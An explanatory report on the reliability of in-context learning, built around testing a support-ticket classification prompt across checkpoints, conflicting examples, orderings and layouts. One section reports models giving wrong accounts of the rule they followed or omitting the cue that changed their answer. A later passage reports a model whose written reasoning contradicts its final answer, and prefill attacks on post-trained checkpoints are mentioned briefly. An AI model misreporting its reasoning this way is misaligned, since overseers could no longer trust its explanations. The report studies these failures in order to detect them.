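On the successive-answer test with sums, the OLMo3 model with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each step added less than 1% to its training. With 494 queries, the Wilson interval runs from about 77% to 84% for the 81% score and ends below 1% for the 0% score, so chance variation in the queries can't account for the drop. Wen and colleagues saw similar jumps in their other tests, including one on whether a model connects facts about a person.

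They checked several ordinary explanations:

- **The model was unstable on everything.** On ten common datasets, covering sentiment, topics, maths problems and general knowledge, its accuracy stayed steady throughout.
- **The scoring exaggerated small changes.** A slight shift in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but the probabilities themselves also swung widely.
- **The model gave answers in the wrong format.** These three tests compare the probabilities of set answers, so the format can't matter.
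- **Training makes the weights jitter.** One further training step hardly changed the results, even with an unusually large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.
- **The models had too little training.** They had received 9 to 90 times the amount of text that a standard formula recommends for their size.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's behaviour swings because its capacity is limited. A model learns shallow habits, such as continuing a count, early in training. The parts of the network behind these habits then compete for capacity with the parts that do the task, and the text in each stretch of training may determine which parts prevail. Wen and colleagues continued training one OLMo3 checkpoint on text chosen to favour either the count or the arithmetic. Its behaviour settled in the chosen direction, but kept swinging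 when the text was chosen at random. This is good evidence that the training text matters, though it comes from only one checkpoint and one test. The results also fit the idea of competition for capacity, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Other research had found hints of such changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reported that a model's error on single texts can jump up or down while its average error falls smoothly. Niu and colleagues warned that a rise in ability may look sudden only because the saved checkpoints are far apart. Wide spacing can't explain a fall to zero between two similar scores, though. Someone who tested OLMo3 only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have missed the fall and concluded that nothing had changed.

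In *From Copying to Composition*, once OLMo-2-7B came to depend mainly on the query, it never went back to depending mainly on the closest example. OLMo-2-13B did go back briefly before changing again. The models and tasks differ from those of Wen and colleagues, so it is still unclear which kinds of behaviour are likely to switch back and forth.

### What a new version can change

A new version of a model may fail a test that the old one passed, even if its scores on ordinary benchmarks haven't moved.

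Scores on similar tasks may also rise and fall at different points in training. Across checkpoints of the same model, scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on film reviews were almost unrelated to scores on topic labels. Scores on rewordings of the same dataset did rise and fall together. A test with prompts close to the company's own is therefore more useful than a general test of "rule-following".

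These swings occurred during pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, and customers rarely receive two neighbouring checkpoints from that stage. Post-training may reduce the differences, but one experiment suggests it doesn't always remove them. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same further training on maths, the first scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the second 29.8%. After general post-training, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the second resisted 21%. This evidence comes mainly from two checkpoints, which were picked because they differed.

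The tests are deliberately simple. Larger models were steadier on the easier ones but showed the same swings on harder ones. Steady scores can also be poor, as when the OLMo3 model with 7 billion weights stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout its training. A current commercial model could change in the same way on a task that is hard for it, though these results don't show that it would fail at "68 − 60".

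### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking the model which rule it used would be easier, but its answer is not always reliable. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a text game. Each model read accounts of earlier adventures and had to work out which weapon defeats which kind of guardian, explain that rule, and act on it. The models that explained the rule better also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.54, but some, most visibly Gemini, played fairly well while giving a wrong account of the rule.

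Copying can produce that result. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often a player would succeed by picking at random among the weapons already seen:

expected success = average of (1 / number of different weapons seen, if the right one is among them; otherwise 0)

A player who picks at random from three weapons in the examples, one of them right, succeeds a third of the time. More examples can lower this figure by adding wrong weapons to choose from. In one of the eight tasks, the models' success rose and fell with this figure instead of improving as the examples became sufficient to identify the rule. The help desk has two labels, so the same calculation gives 50%, and a score near that level is no evidence that the model has learned a rule.

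A model may also leave out the real reason for its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes prompts in which a black square marked the correct option in every demonstration. The final question also had a square beside one option. When the square changed their answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned it 3% of the time, and three reasoning models mentioned it 17% to 35% of the time. These models are old by now, but a company would still need evidence that a newer model mentions such cues more often before relying on its explanations.

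### A test for the ticket prompt

The employee starts by listing the shortcuts that the prompt makes possible. The model might continue a pattern in the order of the labels, repeat the last label, or copy the label of the most similar ticket. For each shortcut, the employee writes queries on which it gives the wrong answer. These should be easy tickets, with both a payment problem and anger or with neither, so that doubt about the rule doesn't affect the result.

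With the two added examples, the prompt has four demonstrations of each label, which the employee can arrange so that URGENT and ROUTINE strictly alternate. If the last demonstration is ROUTINE, the pattern predicts URGENT next, so a plainly routine ticket will show whether the model follows the pattern. That query isn't enough by itself, because a model that merely repeats the last label would also answer ROUTINE and seem to pass. The employee needs both kinds of ticket after both orders:

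| What the model does | Routine ticket, last label ROUTINE | Urgent ticket, last label ROUTINE | Routine ticket, last label URGENT | Urgent ticket, last label URGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the ticket | ROUTINE | URGENT | ROUTINE | URGENT |
| Continues the alternation | URGENT | URGENT | ROUTINE | ROUTINE |
| Repeats the last label | ROUTINE | ROUTINE | URGENT | URGENT |

Running 20 tickets of each kind after both orders gives 80 answers. Suppose the model is right on 39 of the 40 where the alternation points to the correct label, and on 28 of the 40 where it points to the wrong one. The model's answers mostly depend on what the tickets say, but the alternation seems to cause 11 more errors. To check, the employee reruns the 40 conflicting cases with the same demonstrations in an irregular order, keeping the same last label. If the errors disappear, the alternation caused them, and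 the employee can prevent them by avoiding that order in the real prompt.

To test whether the model is copying the label of a similar ticket, the employee writes queries that resemble a demonstration but should get the opposite label. One demonstration is "How do I change the language of the menu?", marked ROUTINE. A matching query might be "How do I change the card you keep charging twice? This is outrageous!" Every candidate rule labels this query urgent, so an answer of ROUTINE would suggest copying. The employee then runs the query again twice, once without the menu question in the prompt and once without a different routine ticket. If only removing the menu question corrects the answer, the model was relying on the similar example.

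A model might also pass all of this without using the demonstrations, because it can already sort tickets by the ordinary meaning of "urgent". In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) found that some models that read images kept their accuracy as demonstrations were added but could not learn a new rule from them. The employee can check for this by replacing the two labels with made-up words such as "tavo" and "mirel" throughout the prompt, including in any written instruction, and removing the sentence that states the rule. If accuracy stays high, the model must be learning from the examples which tickets get which word.

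The company should keep these tickets and rerun them whenever the provider changes the model. If the provider allows it, the help desk can stay on the tested version until the new one passes.

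## What wins when examples contradict prior knowledge, instructions or each other

The tests so far assumed that the demonstrations are correct and agree with the instruction, which is often not true of real prompts. A help desk may use a word in an unusual sense, change its policy but leave the old examples in place, or mislabel a ticket. The model then has two sources that point to different answers, and the overseer has to find out which one it follows.

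### Examples against prior knowledge

Suppose the help desk's old software calls its slowest queue PRIORITY 1 and its fastest PRIORITY 2, and the demonstrations follow that convention. Like flipped labels, these demonstrations contradict what the words usually mean.

An influential early result suggested that such a convention would have little effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 datasets. They compared 16 correctly labelled demonstrations with 16 randomly labelled ones. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

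Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to lay out an answer.

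In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead of randomising them. They used 16 demonstrations per label and scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant the model was following the flipped labels. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, but only to about chance for the original GPT-3 models, and it changed little for small models.

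In these experiments, the base model PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when the examples' labels were flipped, while its post-trained versions never fell clearly below random guessing. But when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the post-trained versions learned them better than the base models did.

### How both results can be true

Random labels and flipped labels are different kinds of evidence. With two labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance. Suppose an ideal learner assumes that each label is right 90% of the time. Each demonstration that fits the usual meaning multiplies the odds of that meaning, against the flipped one, by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each one that contradicts it divides the odds by 9:

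odds after = odds before × 9^(fitting − contradicting)

If 8 of 16 random labels are right, they cancel out the 8 wrong ones and the learner relies on its prior. Even a perfect learner could therefore lose little accuracy with random labels if it already knew the task. If all 16 labels are flipped, however, the odds in favor of the usual labeling shrink by a factor of about 2 × 10^15.

The arithmetic does not explain everything, because most of the models that Min and colleagues tested with only wrong labels performed about the same. The exception was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10% in classification. Model size may explain why the others changed little, since the largest model they used was the base version of GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues also could not push its accuracy below chance.

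The results also depend on the measure, because accuracy doesn't change if the probability of the right label falls from 95% to 60%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) examined these probabilities and found that random labels made the largest LLaMa-2 model worse on all nine tasks. The damage grew with the number of demonstrations, which Min and colleagues had mostly kept at 16. Kossen and colleagues also disputed the idea that small models ignore flipped labels, because the smaller models they tested partly learned them, though with less certainty than ordinary labels.

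Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-J's accuracy on one hate-speech dataset was about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. For single datasets, this figure ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. It was low mostly on tasks the model could barely do, where it had little accuracy to lose.

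Later studies of small models show a mixture of the two influences. In Krishna Kumar (2025), *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly with no demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The second figure is close to chance, so the model neither kept the usual meaning nor fully adopted the flipped one. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence for this, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that the tendency to follow flipped labels grew with model size even between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. The flipped-answer test showed that this tendency can also appear and disappear between checkpoints of one model.

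Giving every example the same label reduces accuracy far more than labelling examples at random. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight demonstrations labelled "cat" and then described a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but never with eight "cat" labels. This behaviour makes some sense, because the rule "always answer cat" fits all eight examples. Similarly, a model shown only urgent tickets may label every ticket urgent.

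A few demonstrations can sometimes overcome a strong prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on altered images in which the correct count contradicts what the models learned in training. Many correct answers had a probability near zero without demonstrations and a much higher one after 16. However, the correct count is visible in the image, while nothing in a ticket shows that PRIORITY 1 means "slow".

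With the PRIORITY labels, a small model is likely to answer inconsistently. A large one will probably follow the examples at least partly, since five of six frontier models followed even a false rule in the work by Li, Liu and colleagues. Post-training could weaken this tendency.

The employee can test this by putting the same tickets in three prompts: one with the company's labels, one with the labels used the usual way round, and one with "tavo" and "mirel" instead. If the model learns the made-up words but not the company's labels, the labels' usual meaning is interfering with learning. Wei and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels more easily than flipped ones. The company could therefore keep the made-up words in the prompt and have its software translate the answers. It could also test adding a sentence that explains the unusual convention,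 although Kossen and colleagues found that such sentences stopped helping once the prompt held many demonstrations.

### Examples against instructions

The company now decides to prioritize outages. It rewrites the instruction so that a ticket is urgent if the customer cannot use the product, and payment problems are routine. It leaves the eight old demonstrations in the prompt, and they still follow the payment rule.

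In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) studied this kind of conflict in 13 models. Each conversation began with an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". Between 1 and 50 questions followed, each with a prewritten answer attributed to the model that broke the instruction, such as "EU". The model then answered a new question itself. Some instructions asked for a fixed phrase, while others required a full reply, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier answers had been translations into French.

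The crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default one, which here is obeying the instruction. Camassa and Shiller recorded the first number at which a model obeyed in half the trials or fewer. The table shows seven of the models and the share of trials in which each obeyed, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase: obeyed | Fixed phrase: crossover | Full reply: obeyed | Full reply: crossover |
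|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed phrases, four of the 13 models reached the crossover after a single contrary answer. Size doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3 235B obeyed less often than Gemma-3 27B. Scores on two standard benchmarks, one of science questions and one of following instructions, didn't predict them either. Training may matter more. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training on preferred and rejected answers raised obedience from 4% to 11% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% for full replies. Later reinforcement learning did not raise it further. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the Llama models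 did so well.

The content of the instruction can move the crossover a lot. When the instruction was true or friendly ("The earth is round", "I love being helpful") and the earlier answers said the opposite, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 87% of the time. When the two were swapped, it obeyed 6% of the time. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't show whether the drop came from the less agreeable instruction or the more agreeable pattern. Either way, an overseer can't assume that a crossover measured with one instruction holds for another.

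The form of the answer also matters, and instructions are more easily overridden when the answers are one-word labels. In a follow-up, three models were told to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", but every earlier answer was "economics". GPT-5.2 reached the crossover after two such answers and Gemma-3 27B after three, while Llama 3.3 followed the instruction 93% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Gemma followed instructions more reliably with replies of one to three varied sentences, even when the replies had nothing to do with the question. So the variety of the replies seems to protect the instruction more than the need to read the question does.

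The ticket prompt also asks for one word, but its old examples contain both labels. A model can't continue them by repeating a single word, so they may influence it less than "economics" does. The employee can measure their influence with 80 tickets on which the new instruction and the old examples disagree: 40 payment tickets from customers whose product works and 40 outage tickets that don't mention payments. The employee runs all 80 with none, two, four and eight of the old examples in the prompt. If the model follows the instruction on 76 tickets without the examples and on 55 with all eight, the examples probably cause most of the 21 extra errors. The remedy is to relabel or replace the examples whenever the rule changes.

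### Flagging the conflict and reasoning first

A company could keep its old examples and warn the model about them. Camassa and Shiller tested such a warning on six models with the "USA" instruction. They told each model that they had written the earlier answers themselves and that it should take care to follow the instruction. Obedience rose in five of the six: from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B, from 8% to 35% in Gemma-3 27B, from 73% to 90% in GPT-5.2, and by less in two others. It fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3.

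The average gain was 8 points, with a 95% interval from −25 to +41, so the test doesn't show that a warning helps models in general. Camassa and Shiller attributed the drop in Llama 3.3 to noise, because they ran only 15 trials at each length. But a drop that large would rarely happen by chance, even in a single set of 15 trials. The warning also repeated the instruction, which may explain some of the gains.

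Reasoning before the answer helped more, although this comparison covered only two models. With fixed phrases, reasoning raised obedience from 17% to 64% in GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4 70B. (The main comparison puts GPT-5.2 without reasoning at 10%, but the gain is large from either starting point.) With full replies, obedience rose from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% in Hermes-4 70B.

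Hermes's written reasoning did not reliably predict its answer. In one trial, after eight answers of "EU", it correctly reasoned that it should answer "USA" but then wrote "EU". In another, after 43 French translations, it reasoned that the user must have asked for Russian by mistake.

Asking a model to forecast its own behaviour also works poorly. Across the 13 models, such forecasts were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting that the model would follow the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted it would obey 14% of the time and obeyed 93% of the time. Asking for a forecast also changed some models' behaviour. Obedience fell from 41% to 14% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 10% to 33% in GPT-5.2.

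Several of these models now have successors, and few real prompts contain 50 identical answers. The results are good evidence that models differ widely, but a company needs to measure the crossover for its own model and prompt.

### One wrong example among correct ones

In the third kind of conflict, one demonstration contradicts the rest. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks that models can hardly do without examples. In one, a question mark stands for an unknown operation:

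```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 = ?
```

Three lines show addition and one shows subtraction, so the best answer is 9. The ideal learner from before, which assumes each example has a 90% chance of being correct, would favour addition over subtraction by at least 9^(3 − 1), or 81 to 1. With seven correct examples and one wrong one, the odds would be more than 500,000 to 1.

The four models tested, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, did much worse than that. A single wrong example among four, six or eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B often applied the wrong example's rule. When that example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer used its operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. Picking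 one of the two wrong operations at random would have given about 50%.

The same error did more damage in some positions than in others, although every example carried equal evidence. Kossen and colleagues found a related effect when they gave models a block of examples with ordinary labels and an equally large block with flipped labels. Predictions leaned towards whichever block came last. It is therefore reasonable for the employee to check first for a wrong label just before the query, but they should test the other positions too.

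Jiao and colleagues then looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. In the early and middle layers, simple classifiers could detect both the correct operation and the wrong one. The models built up confidence in an answer only in the late layers, where the two operations competed. In one set of measurements, a single wrong example lowered the final layer's probability for the correct operation from 53% to 39% and raised the probability for the wrong one from zero to 22%.

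They linked each phase to particular attention heads. Some early and middle heads attended to certain positions much more than others, and their output changed sharply when the example at one of those positions was wrong. Some late heads reduced their support for the correct operation. Switching off five to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy, while switching off random heads lowered it slightly. The largest relative improvements were 11% and 10%, but Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. The heads therefore contribute to the errors but don't fully explain them.

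### One mislabelled ticket

The prompt with the original payment rule has eight demonstrations, so one mislabelled ticket makes 12.5% of the labels wrong. At the average sensitivity Yoo and colleagues measured, the loss would be about 4 points (12.5 × 0.31), and at the sensitivity of their most sensitive dataset, about 10. Results from the tasks Jiao and colleagues used suggest a loss nearer 16. Models could do many of Yoo and colleagues' tasks from prior knowledge, but needed the examples for Jiao and colleagues' tasks. A model that already knows what "urgent" means should therefore lose less than one that has to learn what "tavo" and "mirel" mean from the examples.

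These averages ignore which ticket is wrong, and in this prompt that matters a great deal:

| Mislabelled ticket | Rule that fits all eight labels |
|---|---|
| Calm payment ticket, marked ROUTINE | urgent if it has both features |
| Angry crash ticket, marked URGENT | urgent if it has either feature |
| Angry payment ticket, marked ROUTINE | none of the four |
| Ticket with neither feature, marked URGENT | none of the four |

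In the last two cases, the wrong label conflicts with the other examples, and the payment rule still fits seven of the eight. In the first two, all the examples fit a rule that the company doesn't want, and only the written instruction contradicts them, so a model could weigh the examples correctly and still give the wrong answer.

To find out how much each label matters, the employee can flip one label at a time and run the same 80 diagnostic tickets on all eight versions of the prompt, for a total of 640 answers. In any case, a second person should check the labels before anyone uses the prompt, starting with the calm payment ticket and the angry crash ticket.

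## Measuring the effect of order, wording and choice of examples

Even when every label in the ticket prompt is correct, the model's answers can change with the order of the tickets, the punctuation before each label, and which of many payment complaints the employee includes. These choices should not matter, because none of them changes the rule. Jiao and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the position of a single wrong example. Slightly different prompts could therefore give different accuracies, and an overseer needs to know how much they vary.

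### Order and favoured labels in early models

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews in a prompt on several GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy at telling praise from criticism, while others gave about 50%, which is chance. Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on a version with 0.8 billion. Across the 24 orders, scores on a small GPT-3 model and on the largest one had a rank correlation of only 0.05.

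Most of the bad orders failed in the same way, with the model giving nearly every review the same label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, who saw reordering alone move a GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%, traced such failures to three biases:

- **Frequent answers.** When GPT-3 completed factual sentences after four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the demonstrations. Only 24.7% should have.
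- **Recent answers.** A prompt with mostly positive reviews but a negative one at the end led the model to call nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- **Common words.** GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", probably because "book" is the commoner word in its training text.

### Correcting for a favoured label

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data. They kept the demonstrations and replaced the query with "N/A", which is neither praise nor criticism. In their example the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. To remove this lean, they divided the probability of each label by its probability for the empty input and chose the label with the highest result:

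corrected score = P(label | query) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. It improved average accuracy by up to 30 points. When Lu and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 model, accuracy rose but still varied widely with the order of the examples.

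Their own remedy was to pick a better order. They had the model write new inputs, discarded the labels it gave them, and ran every order on these inputs. They then preferred the order with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

entropy = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 95-to-5 split has an entropy of 0.20. Using entropy to choose the order of examples raised accuracy by a relative 13%, averaged over 11 tasks.

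Both methods assume that an unbiased model would use the labels about equally, which can be wrong for support tickets. An empty ticket, for example, is routine under all four candidate rules. If the model correctly gives it a 90% probability of ROUTINE, the correction would label every ticket with a lower probability of ROUTINE as URGENT. The correction also needs the label probabilities, which not every provider makes available. The employee can instead count the model's labels on a test set with a known number of urgent tickets. If 40 of 80 tickets are urgent and the model labels 65 as URGENT, it is biased towards that label.

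### Layout and separators

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt, such as capitals, spacing, the separator after a field name and the numbering of options. They kept the examples, their order and the wording fixed. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest gap they reported was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B.

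Layout could even change which of two models scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights. When one model led by at least two points on one layout, the other led by at least two points on a different layout about 14% of the time. They therefore argued that researchers should report a range of scores over plausible layouts.

Running every layout on every query is expensive, so the tool FormatSpread tests layouts in small batches. Before each batch, it draws a plausible accuracy for each layout based on the results so far, then tests the layout with the highest draw, so promising layouts get most of the testing. It spends half its budget looking for the best layout and half for the worst. With GPT-3.5 and 320 layouts, the search cost less than $10 per task on average and found a median gap of 6.4 points between the best and worst layouts.

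In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Accuracy with worst character | Accuracy with best character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% |
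| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% |

The 46-point gap for GPT-4o is larger than the usual effect of changing the separator. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its score with the worst character, a question mark, was more than four standard deviations below average. A few unsuitable characters probably cause most of the gap. A new line was among the best separators, and the ticket prompt already uses one.

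Telling the model which character separated the examples also helped. It raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8%, though Llama-3.1-70B gained only 1.5 points on a set of science questions.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Ordinary changes of order now seem to matter less than the early results suggest, at least for average accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on classification, exam questions and mathematics. They used ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy when only the order changed and when only the set changed. The averages were 2.0 points for order and 2.3 for the choice of examples. Here are five of the models:

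| Model | Order changed | Examples changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Larger models' results generally varied a little less, but GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than many of the small open models. The two columns partly reflect the same effect, because changing the set of examples also changes which example comes last.

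A standard deviation can't be compared directly with the gap between the best and worst results, because that gap grows with the number of versions tried. If results are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten versions and 4.1 for thirty. A standard deviation of 2 points means a gap of about 6 points over ten orders, which is close to the median that Sclar and colleagues found for layout. Gaps of 40 or 70 points do occur, but they are unusual.

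Some newer models are still biased towards one label. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. About half did. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes a few examples, it answered "yes" to 98.7% of the clauses and was right on 53.9%. With a description of the task and no examples, it answered "yes" to 45.5% and was right on 92.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were right on over 96% with the standard prompt.

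Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells an alternative to using language models directly, and they tested the simpler prompt on only one task. They attributed the failure to the format of the standard prompt without testing which part of it was responsible. Still, the failure was large, and an overseer who knew roughly how many clauses contained the promise could have detected it from the share of "yes" answers alone.

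Post-training seems to make models less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found this when comparing post-trained models with their base versions, and also found that sensitivity fell substantially between zero-shot and one-shot prompts. But *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four post-trained models on five ways of specifying the output format and found sharp differences in sensitivity, even though the researchers padded the prompts to similar lengths. They counted separately how often software could read the answer. An overseer should do the same, because an answer such as "This one looks urgent" may be correct even if the company's software can't process it.

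Most of these studies used small open models, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the company still has to measure the effect on its own model.

### Measuring the spread for the ticket prompt

The original six tickets have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders, and the eight in the revised prompt have 40,320. If the company had 30 labelled tickets of each kind and chose three urgent and three routine ones, it could write about 12 billion different prompts. The employee can therefore test only a sample of the possible prompts.

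The employee keeps the queries, the instruction and the model version fixed, and sets the software to always choose the most likely token so that random sampling doesn't add to the spread. The employee then draws ten sets of demonstrations and puts each set in ten random orders. With 80 queries, this produces 8,000 one-word answers.

Each set should have the same mix of tickets as the revised prompt: three angry tickets about payment, one calm ticket about payment, one angry ticket about a crash, and three tickets that are neither angry nor about payment. Without the calm payment ticket, more candidate rules would fit the set, and the test would mix the effect of this ambiguity with the effect of choosing one complaint over another.

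Li and colleagues give formulas for separating order from choice. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy with set i in order j, where there are M sets and P orders:

order sensitivity = average over the M sets of SD[a(i, 1), …, a(i, P)]

selection sensitivity = average over the P orders of SD[a(1, j), …, a(M, j)]

To use "the same order" for different sets, they first sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same shuffle to all of them. Here is an invented result with three sets and three orders:

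| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | SD across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 90% | 86% | 88% | 2.0 |
| Set B | 84% | 88% | 86% | 2.0 |
| Set C | 92% | 90% | 94% | 2.0 |
| SD across sets | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | |

Order sensitivity is 2.0 points, and selection sensitivity, the average of the bottom row, is 3.4 points. The employee should report an average of 89% and a range of 84% to 94%, because reporting only the 94% would overstate what an ordinary prompt achieves. The same design works for wording and layout, for example with five versions of the instruction in place of the orders.

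If the company will always use one fixed prompt, the employee should test that exact prompt. The spread then shows how much a later edit might change the results. A provider can also change the model without changing its name. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 cases wrong and failed all ten further attempts at each of the seven. By April, the model with the same name missed only about one of the 68. The employee should therefore date each measurement and repeat it from time to time.

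The company might want to use the best order it finds. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders on separate labelled data was enough to get within 2% of the best accuracy on classification tasks, and that about 250 labelled queries were enough to compare the orders. The gain is modest, though. If the standard deviation across orders is 2 points, the best of 32 should be only about 4 points better than an average one. An order chosen on one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another set, so the search for a good order has to be repeated for each new task.

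### The success rate of a single query

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same across orders while many single answers change. Two orders may both score 90% and still disagree on as many as 20% of the tickets, if their errors fall on different ones. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B with eight random orders and found that a very high proportion of inputs were sensitive to the order. Someone predicting the answer to one ticket therefore needs to measure how much the order affects that ticket.

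Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, use the success rate under random demonstrations, which is the share of randomly drawn demonstration sets with which the model answers a given query correctly. With T draws, the estimate is

r = number of correct answers / T

If the model labels a calm payment ticket URGENT with 6 of 20 random sets of examples, r is 0.3. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52, so 20 draws give only a rough estimate of r.

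The average of r over all queries is the expected accuracy with random demonstrations, but very different distributions of r can have the same average. An average of 67% could mean that every query succeeds with about two-thirds of the demonstration sets, or that two-thirds of the queries always succeed and the rest always fail. Wang and colleagues' results are closer to the second case. They gave Llama 3-8B 1,000 random demonstration sets for each test query. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 62.9% of queries succeeded with at least three-quarters of the sets, 25.8% succeeded with fewer than a tenth, and about 11% were in between.

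A model's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it will answer a single query correctly, and better demonstrations can't help much with most queries. Testing a query with a few dozen randomly drawn sets of demonstrations will often show whether better ones could help.

### What several attempts can achieve

For the queries in between, trying more sets raises the chance that at least one of them works. If the sets are independent draws, each fails with probability 1 − r and all K of them fail with probability (1 − r)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

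1 − (1 − r)^K

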